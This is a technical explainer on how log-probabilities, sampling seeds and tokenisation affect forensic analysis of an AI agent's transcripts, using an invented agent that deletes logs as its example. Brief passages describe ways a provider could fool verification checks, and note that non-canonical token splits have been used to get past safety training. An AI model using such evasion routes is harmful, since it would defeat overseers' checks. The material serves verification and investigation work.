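An API may return log-probabilities for the visible answer but leave out the reasoning that came before it. The answer's log-probabilities are then conditional on text the user can't see. For example, a final "Yes" might have a probability of 0.99 after a chain of thought that settled on yes, even though only half of the model's runs would reach that conclusion.

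The settings can also be hidden. The post about GPT-5.2 says that OpenAI's API used to reject any top-p other than 0.98, and suggests that it may now accept other values and ignore them. That suggestion is one user's guess, but it would be hard to rule out without seeing the code or the distribution.

Anyone can recompute an open-weight model's log-probabilities from the transcript, and a company can do the same for its own models. The recomputed numbers will be close to the originals but usually not identical.

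### Why the same sum comes out differently

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Floating-point addition therefore isn't associative, meaning that the order in which the additions are done can change the result.

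*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), gives a more extreme case. It takes four numbers ranging from a ten-billionth to 1, and their negatives, so the true total is zero. Adding the eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every layer, so a change of order can move the logits slightly.

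The operations that a language model uses to generate text generally don't depend on which of the graphics processor's many cores finishes first. When He and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. They argue that differences between a model's runs are not caused by cores adding their results in whatever order they finish.

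The same request can get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet, although other users' text never mixes with it. A server groups requests into a batch and processes them together. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each list among several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order of addition.

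Horace He and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. In theory, every completion should have been the same, but they got 80 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, after the date of Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Greedy decoding is especially sensitive where the top two logits are nearly equal, because a tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen, and all the later text then builds on that token. So a greedy output is nearly certain only on an idealised machine. In this experiment, the choice at almost any single position was very stable, but no exact output made up more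 than 7.8% of the completions.

When He and colleagues rewrote the operations so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and their improved version took 42. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode of this kind, which is still in beta, requires recent Nvidia processors and may run more slowly. An investigator can't assume that an agent's operator had it switched on.

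### When a different engine scores the text

Investigators often score a transcript with different software from the software that generated it. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured how much this matters, because their training systems routinely generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and then recompute the probabilities with a separate training engine.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities from two such engines running the same weights on the same text. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference was small, but the largest single-token difference in a batch could approach 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

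The paper also follows one sentence that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote by greedy decoding, beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The probabilities from the generating engine and the training engine agree closely at most positions. But at "that", the training engine's top choice was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of about 0.56. Someone who rescored the sentence on the training engine, knowing that the agent had used greedy decoding, would wrongly conclude that the same weights and settings couldn't have produced "that". A token that seems to break the sampling rules is therefore strong evidence of tampering or a wrong log only if it breaks them by more than numerical error can explain.

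To test whether these differences do harm, the researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. In one experiment, the reward of a model trained with ordinary vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after a promising start, while the same training with VeXact reached 0.753. This suggests that the mismatch doesn't always average out like random noise. It doesn't show that a single rescored transcript is badly wrong, because training compounds small errors over hundreds of updates.

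For a whole transcript, the average difference per token matters more than the largest one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured this average for models that learn from a teacher model's scores on their own responses. For each token the inference engine drew, they subtracted the training engine's log-probability from the inference engine's. With unmodified vLLM at the usual 16-bit precision, the average was 0.0008 nats per token.

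This is a signed average, so positive and negative differences partly cancel. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The average is positive because text that an engine has drawn tends to be slightly more probable under that engine than under any other.

Over 5,000 tokens, an average difference of 0.0008 nats per token adds up to 4 nats, so the training engine would on average give the transcript a probability about 55 times lower than the engine that generated it. If the differences are small and roughly bell-shaped, their variance is about twice their mean, so the totals for individual 5,000-token transcripts would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 nats.

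A 4-nat difference between engines would have no visible effect on a test against entropy, because the ordinary scatter in a 5,000-token transcript's surprisal was about 71 nats in the earlier example. But a likelihood ratio of 50 between two explanations is only about 4 nats, so a change of engine could produce it alone. It is sensible to score both explanations on the same engine, ideally the one that generated the text, and to distrust any ratio that a change of engine could produce.

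Altered engines can produce much larger mismatches. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested some that stored the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantisation) and others that used outdated weights or weights with added noise. Among the configurations that did no meaningful damage to training, the largest mismatch was over 200 times the standard engine's, or more than 0.16 nats per token. Over a 500-token report, that adds up to more than 80 nats, enough to make an ordinary report look suspicious when someone scores it with the unaltered model.

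The largest single-token differences tend to occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, and every later layer then works from different numbers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that these differences in expert selection greatly increase the number of extreme differences between engines.

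They also explain which tokens suffer most. Their measure is the shift in a token's log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), from one engine to the other. If the training engine gives the token a probability of *p* and the shift is ε, then the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × exp(ε)

With a shift of 1, the two probabilities of a token with *p* = 0.99 differ by a factor of 1.02, so the log-probabilities hardly differ. For a token with *p* = 0.01, the factor is 2.70, a difference of 0.99 nats. The measured shifts were typically about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens. The log-probabilities of unlikely tokens are therefore the least reproducible, and those are usually the tokens an investigator wants to examine.

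### When the sampling software is broken

The programs described so far worked as intended, but in August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made several of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Two of the bugs interfered with how the software chose tokens.

One of them sometimes removed the most probable token. Claude runs across many chips, which have to agree on the most probable tokens before the program draws one. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and the program dropped that token. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable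 tokens. For certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models.

The other fault, caused by a server misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the foreign characters to the fault that dropped likely tokens, but Anthropic describes the two problems as separate.

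In this case, improbable text did point to a cause outside the model. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer would be very unlikely if Claude were running correctly, and far more likely if the server were corrupting the token probabilities. Anthropic investigated because of user complaints, though, not log-probabilities. The company's standard evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

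The two faults would presumably have left different traces in a log. If the software drops a token with a probability of 0.9, whatever it draws instead has a raw probability of at most 0.1, so the raw log shows a surprisal of at least 2.3 nats at a position where one token had most of the probability. But if the server wrongly computes a high probability for a Thai character, it may log that same value, and the record will look normal. Only rescoring the text on a healthy server would expose that error, so rescoring is worthwhile even when the original record is complete.

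The strange outputs alone did not identify the fault. Anthropic reports that the symptoms varied between platforms and pointed to no single cause. The top-token fault even behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's engineers had to reproduce the error in a small test program before they could explain it.

### Could have written it, or did write it

Anyone with the weights can compute log-probabilities for a text the model never wrote, so showing that the model wrote a text requires a different kind of record. The most useful item in that record is the seed, the number a program uses to generate its apparently random choices.

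vLLM and most other modern engines choose tokens with the Gumbel-max trick, which runs faster on graphics processors than picking a random point on a line of tokens. The program generates a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the chance of choosing each token exactly equals its softmax probability. To get such a number, a program can pick *u* at random between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln(−ln *u*).

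Here is one draw for the four-word vocabulary from Jurafsky and Martin, with invented noise and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | −0.19 | 1.01 |
| the | 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| that | −0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

The sampler picks "the", although "all" was more probable. A different seed would produce different noise and might lead to another word. Repeating the calculation with the same seed produces the same noise, and so "the" again, unless numerical error changes the gap between "the" and "that" by more than 0.18.

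Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. In their method, Token-DiFR, a verifier takes the prompt, the output and the seed, and runs a trusted copy of the model over the whole output in a single pass. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise and works out which token has the highest total. If the provider's token is the same, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

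The experiments tested three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, with about a million tokens for each configuration. The correct model was run on different processors and with different software to learn how large harmless differences can be. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

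The method could detect 4-bit quantisation, which providers may use to save money, within 300 tokens. Its AUC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when only the model's working memory of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits. With the 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware, the basic score couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Often more than 95% of tokens match even when the setup is slightly wrong, so a short matching passage is weak evidence that the setup was right.

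A simpler test, which averages the surprisal of the provider's tokens, needs no seed. It did better than Token-DiFR on the small temperature change, but needed about five to ten times as much text to detect faults such as quantisation. A provider that quantised the model could also easily evade it by adjusting the temperature until the average surprisal matched the honest model's, which reduced detection almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the quantisation, because many different texts have the same average surprisal but a fixed seed leaves almost no choice of tokens.

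Some verification schemes store internal values from the network, or the log-probabilities of the top tokens, and check that they agree with the text. Passing such a check shows that the network would compute those values when given that text, but not that the text came from the model's sampler. Karvonen and colleagues call the first property reconstructability and the second generation authenticity. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, save the results, and get a perfect score. The same objection applies to their own second method, Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal values and can detect 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens.

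Even when the list of log-probabilities is complete and accurate, a person may therefore have typed the agent's message or prefilled its opening words. A fixed seed gives stronger evidence that the model sampled the text. If the recorded seed reproduces the 500-token report, which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, at nearly every position, coincidence isn't a serious explanation.

That depends on someone fixing the seed beforehand. A forger who can choose it afterwards could try seeds until one produced the desired text. This would take about six attempts on average for "I deleted the logs." with its stop, which has a probability of 0.18, but far too many to be feasible for the 500-token report.

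The check also requires the weights, the provider's exact sampling procedure and the seed for each request, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so a user of an open-weight model can test a provider without a seed. However, a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests alone. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the verifier needs thousands of tokens to reach a verdict, the verdict applies to the whole batch of responses, not to any particular one.

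## How does splitting text into tokens change the number?

The model can write the 19 characters of the agent's message "I deleted the logs." as many different sequences of tokens. The log-probability of −1.58 correctly measures how likely the program was to draw one of these sequences, the five tokens it drew, but slightly understates how likely those characters were to appear.

### One string, many splits

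A byte-pair tokeniser keeps a ranked list of the merges that built its vocabulary, such as the merge of a and b in the earlier example. It splits a new text by starting from single characters and repeatedly applying the highest-ranked merge that fits, until none fits (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*). The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, known as its canonical tokenisation.

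Turning tokens back into text is simpler because the program only joins the pieces, which works for any sequence of tokens. Different sequences can therefore produce the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, whose tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing". The vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing", which join into the same word but are a non-canonical tokenisation of it.

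A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the string. "Log" has four: log, lo+g, l+og and l+o+g. A real vocabulary lacks some of these fragments, but the number of splits still grows exponentially with length. Geh and colleagues calculate that the abstract of their own paper has more than 10²⁶⁷ splits under Llama 2's tokeniser.

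The training text usually contains only canonical sequences. But the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can still write "Th" followed by "ing".

### Adding up the splits

The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it:

P(string | context) = Σ P(token sequence | context)

Here are some invented figures for the word "logs" after "I deleted the":

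| Split | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| logs | 0.95 | 0.9500 |
| log + s | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| l + ogs | 0.0005 × 0.20 | 0.0001 |

If no other split matters, the sum is 0.9511, and the log-probability rises from −0.0513 to −0.0501. The token "s" has a probability of only 0.05 after "log" because the tokeniser always turned that pair into "logs" in the training text.

The canonical tokenisation is one term of the sum, so its probability can never exceed the string's. (The sum covers only identical characters. Different wordings of the same message are a separate matter.)

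Researchers disagree about whether to add the probabilities of the other ways to split a text into tokens. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that scoring only one split mixes up the quality of the language model with the quality of its tokeniser. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, object that a model has never seen non-canonical sequences (splits its tokeniser would not produce) in training and may not behave sensibly on them. Vieira, Liu and colleagues treat any probability on such sequences as a mistake to remove.

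The probability that an agent would output certain characters is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell them. The sum includes non-canonical sequences, even if their probability comes from a flaw in training, because the program can still draw those tokens. The probability of the recorded token sequence alone doesn't require this sum.

### How much probability the usual method leaves out

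Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a long text. Geh and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting how many true-or-false settings of a logical formula's variables make the formula true. In their proof, each way of splitting part of a string stands for setting one variable to true or false, so summing over the splits counts the settings that work.

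Researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling instead. They draw a few splits from some convenient distribution *Q* that produces only valid splits of the string, divide each split's probability under the model by its probability under *Q*, and average the results:

P(string) ≈ (1/*K*) Σ P(splitₖ) / *Q*(splitₖ)

Cao and Rimell applied this to models trained on English and German news. The sum made almost no difference on other news text, but it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. Perplexity per word on those abstracts was about 179, which corresponds to 5.2 nats, and a 1.9% drop reduces that by only 0.02 nats.

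*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM with a version of *Q* built from the language model itself. The gap in log-likelihood was usually below 0.5%, but it reached 1.3% to 1.6% on Twitter posts, 1.3% on Basque and 2% on transcribed speeches. For 90% of the words in Wikipedia articles, the canonical split had over 99.9% of the estimated probability, but for 0.7%, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine", it had less than half.

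For the 500-token report with a surprisal of 250 nats, a gap of 0.5% is 1.25 nats, so the string would be about 3.5 times as probable as its canonical tokenisation. A gap of 2% is 5 nats, or a factor of about 150. Neither gap would change the result of a test against entropy, but the 2% gap could affect a comparison where the likelihood ratio is close.

Geh and colleagues also found that the canonical probability was close to the sum, both in exact calculations for short strings and in estimates for longer ones. They then searched for exceptions and found some. Google's Gemma model gave the canonical split of "tongueless", "tong+uel+ess", 47% of the word's probability and gave "tongue+less" 52%. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split had 0.04% and another split had 99.5%. Scoring only the canonical tokens of that word would overstate its surprisal by 7.8 nats.

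All these models are small or old, and newer results don't agree with one another. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, 2025) report a far larger gap for Llama 3.1 8B. On a sample of Wikipedia text, its surprisal was 0.66 bits per byte with canonical tokens and 0.53 with an approximate sum over possible splits, about 19% lower. Microsoft's phi-4 showed a similar drop. They attribute the gap to the models putting noticeable probability on non-canonical splits, and they found that the most likely split was often non-canonical.

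That result is hard to reconcile with the other findings. At about 5.5 characters per word, a gap of 0.13 bits per byte would mean that canonical tokenisations held only around 60% of a typical word's probability, yet the same paper describes the probability as usually "highly concentrated" on them. The sample was also only 4,000 bytes long. If the 19% carried over to the 500-token report, the gap would be nearly 50 nats, so anyone who needs the probability of a string should estimate the gap for the model and kind of text they are using.

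Vieira, Liu and colleagues instead remove non-canonical token sequences from the model's distribution. Their simplest method checks each possible next token, sets its probability to zero if it would make the sequence non-canonical, and rescales the rest. With this method or a more exact one, the surprisal of ordinary test passages fell by at most 2.6 bits each, out of totals between about 160 and 370 bits. An operator who adopts such a filter changes the sampling settings and has to account for that when computing log-probabilities.

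The more exact method keeps only outputs that are canonical throughout and divides their probabilities by *Z*, the share of all outputs that pass. The gain in bits is −log₂ *Z*. The GPT-2 and Llama 3 models gained 0.8 to 2.0 bits, so only between a quarter and a little over half of their complete outputs were canonical. The gap per word can still be small, because one odd split anywhere makes a long output non-canonical.

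### When a prompt stops inside a token

Suppose an operator prefills "I deleted the log" and wants to know how likely the model is to add an "s". The tokeniser ends the prefill with the token "log". In this invented example, "s" has a probability of 0.05 after that token. But when the model writes the sentence itself, almost every text that begins "I deleted the log" continues with "s", because "logs" is a single token with a probability of 0.95 after "I deleted the".

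In the training text, the token "log" appeared only where the next letter wasn't an "s", since the tokeniser would otherwise have used "logs". When a prefill ends with "log", the model therefore treats an "s" as unlikely to come next.

Phan and colleagues show that better training can't fix this. They imagine a source that produces a string of As and Bs, and a tokeniser with the tokens A, B and AA that always takes the longest match. Two As in a row become AA, so a single A token is always followed by B. A perfectly trained model will predict B with certainty after that token, even if an A in the source is usually followed by another A.

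A trailing space in the prompt can be enough to cause the problem. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model gave " one" a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen". GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes the space and the word as a single token, so "one" would rarely have followed a separate space token in training.

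The correction is to condition on the characters of the prompt, however the tokeniser would split them:

P(next characters | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + next characters) / P(text starts with prompt)

Phan and colleagues calculate both terms by going back to an earlier token that the following text can't have changed. They then add up the probabilities of all tokens that could complete the remaining characters, repeating the calculation where completing them takes more than one token. In the example, going back to "the" is enough. The probability that the text continues with "logs" is 0.95, and the probability that it continues with either "logs" or "log" is 0.97, so the chance of an "s" is 0.95 / 0.97, or about 98%. When Phan and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on artificial sequences with known probabilities, it recovered those probabilities accurately, while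 the standard calculation did not.

This method treats non-canonical sequences as impossible, but the method from Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues includes them. It adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell out the whole prompt, allowing only the last token to run past its end. They call this set of sequences a covering. For "I deleted the log", the covering contains "logs", "log" and "l+ogs" after "the", with a total probability of 0.9701. The continuations with an "s" total 0.9511, and dividing this by 0.9701 gives the probability that "s" comes next, which is again about 98%.

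The covering of the prompt "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members under GPT-2's tokeniser, but the one that ends in the token " world" holds 98% of the probability. A program can therefore keep only the few most probable members. In tests on four newer models, keeping more than about eight brought little further improvement.

An older remedy, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to start with the removed characters. This works for the proverb with the trailing space but fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Removing the "l" leaves " wor", and the most likely next token is "l" again. The model then writes "worlwide".

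If an agent's operator did prefill a sentence with a trailing space, 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be the correct raw probability of "one" in that run, but it would be a mistake to conclude that "one" was an implausible way to continue the sentence according to the model's probabilities. An investigator who finds a very unlikely token right after a prefill should first check whether the prefill ended inside a token.

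### Leading spaces and the probability of a word

The same ambiguity affects the end of a word. Most models attach the space between words to the token that follows, so you can't tell from the token " log" whether the word is finished. The next token might be " file", which starts a new word, or "book", which makes "logbook". The probability of " log" includes both possibilities.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction:

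P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × P(new word next | context, word) / P(new word next | context)

"New word next" means that the following token starts a word or that the text ends. Whether a full stop counts depends on how the researcher defines a word. Suppose that after " log", the probabilities are 0.05 for "s", 0.10 for "book" and 0.85 for tokens that don't extend the word, including punctuation. If every token that can follow "the" starts a new word, the denominator is 1. The word "log" then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.017 instead of 0.02, which raises its surprisal by 0.16 nats.

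The formula moves surprisal between words but hardly changes the total. The numerator for one word is the denominator for the next, so they cancel when someone multiplies the probabilities of consecutive words. The log-probability of a complete output needs no such correction. The correction matters when an investigator wants the probability of a single word, such as how likely the agent was to write "log" rather than a longer word that starts with it.

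Pimentel and Meister note that many studies in linguistics left this correction out. When they repeated some of those analyses, including one that uses surprisal to predict how long people spend reading each word, the numbers shifted measurably but the conclusions stayed the same.

### When stored text is split again

An agent's log often stores only text. Scoring that text later requires retokenisation, which means running the tokeniser on the stored text. This produces the canonical tokens, which may differ from the ones the model sampled.

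Suppose the agent drew "log" and then "s", a pair with a probability of 0.001, or a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The saved text is "logs", which the tokeniser turns into one token, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.95. Rescoring therefore hides the rare event. The error can also go the other way. If Gemma had written "Hypnopaturist" with its preferred split, rescoring the text would overstate the word's surprisal by 7.8 nats.

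Retokenisation can also change the number of tokens. Vieira, Liu and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokeniser turns "Th+inging" into "T+hing+ing", which shifts every later token by one position. Later probabilities can change too, because they are now conditioned on a different sequence. Cao and Rimell found that a repeated word had much higher perplexity when its second appearance was split differently from its first.

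Tokenising each message in a transcript separately and joining the results can also produce a different sequence from tokenising the whole transcript at once. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, merges two line breaks into one token at the end of a text but keeps them as two tokens if a word follows.

How often a model writes non-canonical tokens depends on the model and on what it writes. Geh and colleagues found that the share of canonical outputs fell as texts got longer, and that most of the exceptions were not in English. Many contained unusual characters or were computer code, which agents write a lot of. But Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Broken Tokens?* that models consistently wrote canonical tokens, even when their input was split in unusual ways. Their main tests used post-trained models, while Geh and colleagues sampled outputs without a prompt.

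The context can also be non-canonical if someone supplies tokens directly instead of text. Zheng and colleagues randomly split the questions in 20 benchmarks into finer pieces than usual. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, but OLMo 2 7B kept only 73%. Base models often responded with misspelt nonsense such as "haviin". Stronger models were more robust in these English tests, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness varies between languages and scripts and doesn't simply follow from model strength.

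That paper also notes that attackers have used non-canonical splits of harmful English requests to get past models' safety training. A log that stores only characters would show an ordinary-looking request, not the unusual tokens the model received.

As Li and colleagues say, the remedy is to pass on the token ids, the numbers that identify each token in the vocabulary. With the ids, anyone can score the sequence that the model read and wrote. They can also turn the sequence into text and split it again, and if the same ids come back, it was canonical. If only the text survives, the canonical score is usually the best available estimate, but nobody can tell from it which tokens the program drew.

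### Comparing models with different tokenisers

An average per token depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose two models give the same 2,000-byte report the same probability, with a surprisal of 250 nats, but their tokenisers split it differently:

| Model | Tokens | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.500 | 1.65 | 0.18 |
| B | 400 | 0.625 | 1.87 | 0.18 |

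Model B has the higher perplexity only because it uses fewer and longer tokens. Dividing by something that both models share removes the difference. Cao and Rimell divide by the number of words between spaces, and Chirkova and colleagues by the number of characters. The most general choice is the byte, the unit in which computers store text:

bits per byte = total surprisal in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

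An unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three, so bits per byte and bits per character differ outside plain English. Bits per byte is also still an average, with the same weaknesses as any other average.

When comparing how well two models explain the same report, it is simpler to use each model's total log-probability without dividing by length. Both totals refer to the same string, so their difference is the log of the likelihood ratio, except that each total leaves out the non-canonical splits. If model A gives the report −250 nats and model B gives it −262, the difference is 12 nats. If including the other splits would raise each total by no more than 2% of its size, that difference could shrink to about 7 or grow to about 17.

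## How likely was the behaviour, as opposed to the wording?

The probability of the agent's exact message is only a lower bound on the probability that it would report deleting the logs. The agent could have reported the same thing by writing "The log files are gone" or "I removed the logs", and each of these wordings has a probability of its own. The behaviour probability is their total:

P(behaviour | context) = Σ P(output | context), over all outputs that count as the behaviour

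Suppose the agent has twenty ways to report deleting the logs, each with a probability of 2%, and only one way to report leaving them alone, with a probability of 10%. "I left the logs alone" is then five times as probable as any single message about the deletion, but the agent is four times as likely to report the deletion, because the probabilities of those twenty messages add up to 40%.

An output's log-probability splits into a part for the behaviour and a part for the wording:

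log P(output) = log P(behaviour) + log P(output | behaviour)

For each of the twenty messages, the log-probability of −3.91 is the sum of −0.92 for the behaviour and −3.00 for the wording, up to rounding. In a long text, the wording accounts for nearly all of the surprisal. If a 500-token report has a surprisal of 250 nats and the behaviour it describes had a probability of 0.9, the behaviour accounts for 0.1 nats and the wording for the other 249.9.

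The probability of the exact output is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, which is useful when the exact output is likely. The message "I deleted the logs.", including its stop token, had a probability of about 0.18, so the agent had at least an 18% chance of reporting the deletion. If the exact output had a low probability, we can't infer from that how likely the behaviour was.

The sum also depends on what counts as the behaviour. Reporting a deletion is different from deleting something. An agent can also delete a file in several ways, such as running a shell command, writing a short script, or overwriting the file with empty content. Anyone estimating the probability has to define the behaviour first, preferably before reading the transcript.

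### Competition between surface forms

Researchers ran into this problem with multiple-choice tests of language models, where they usually scored each listed answer by its probability and took the highest as the model's choice. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't listed. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so "Whirlpool bath" can score lower than "Puddle" even if most of the probability goes to some kind of bath. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

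Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:")

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity roughly cancels. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on the easier part of ARC, another science test, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

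The score can rank answers, but it isn't the probability of a behaviour and can exceed 1. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) add that it may rank answers differently from the sum over all wordings. More directly, they measure how much probability falls outside the listed answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, their total with "puddle" would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the model's choice.

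The same reasoning puts limits on the probability of a behaviour. Suppose the probabilities of the known messages reporting a deletion add up to 0.30, and those of the known messages reporting anything else add up to 0.60. The remaining 0.10 could belong to either group, so the probability of reporting a deletion is between 0.30 and 0.40. The messages have to be complete outputs, because adding the probability of a text to that of its opening words would count some runs twice.

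These limits are tight only when a few strings hold most of the probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions often meet this condition if the prompt lists the answers. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed the models' choice on at most 5% of questions. An agent picking from a fixed menu of tool names is in a similar position. For a 500-token report, any list of known wordings has a total probability near zero, so the limits are useless.

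### Grouping samples by meaning

The practical alternative for longer outputs is to sample several and sort them by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published an automatic way to do this, called semantic entropy, in 2024. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a program draws several responses to the same prompt, puts two in the same class if each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the classes instead of the strings.

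Suppose ten sampled messages are all worded differently, but six report deleting the logs, three report archiving them and one asks for permission. Counting each wording as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten outcomes. Grouping the messages by meaning gives 0.90 nats. The 60% share for deletion, which is used to calculate the second figure, is an estimate of the probability of the behaviour.

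The original method can weight classes by the responses' log-probabilities. If a company doesn't supply those, the method can use the share of samples in each class instead, so it also works on closed models. A later variant, Kernel Language Entropy, drops the all-or-nothing classes and records how many directions of implication hold between each pair of responses. This helps with pairs such as "I deleted the logs" and "I deleted the logs and restarted the service", where only the longer message implies the shorter. Requiring implication in both directions would put them in separate classes, although an investigator asking about deletion would want to count both.

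Other recent work addresses what a single entropy figure leaves out. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) keeps a separate total for the probability that falls outside the meanings the researcher has listed, a sensible precaution with agents because they do things nobody thought to list. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most methods for reporting only total uncertainty and discusses ways to divide it. One way is to give the model several clarified versions of an ambiguous request. Disagreement among its answers to a single version then reflects the model's lack of knowledge rather than the ambiguity. If an operator had asked the agent to "tidy the server", the split between deleting and archiving might disappear once the operator specified which to do.

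A semantic entropy of zero means that every sample had the same meaning. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that this can happen when all the samples give the same wrong answer.

### When the model reasons before it acts

Chains of thought create the same problem in a form that is easier to miss, because the log shows only the action's probability given the reasoning before it. From the prompt alone, the action's probability is a sum over every chain of thought the model might have written:

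P(action | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(action | prompt, reasoning)

Here is an invented case in which the agent's reasoning settles whether it deletes the logs:

| Conclusion of the reasoning | Share of runs | Probability of deleting afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs are safe to delete | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| The logs should stay | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.05, so the agent would delete the logs in only one run out of twenty, even though the transcript of such a run shows an action with a probability of 0.99.

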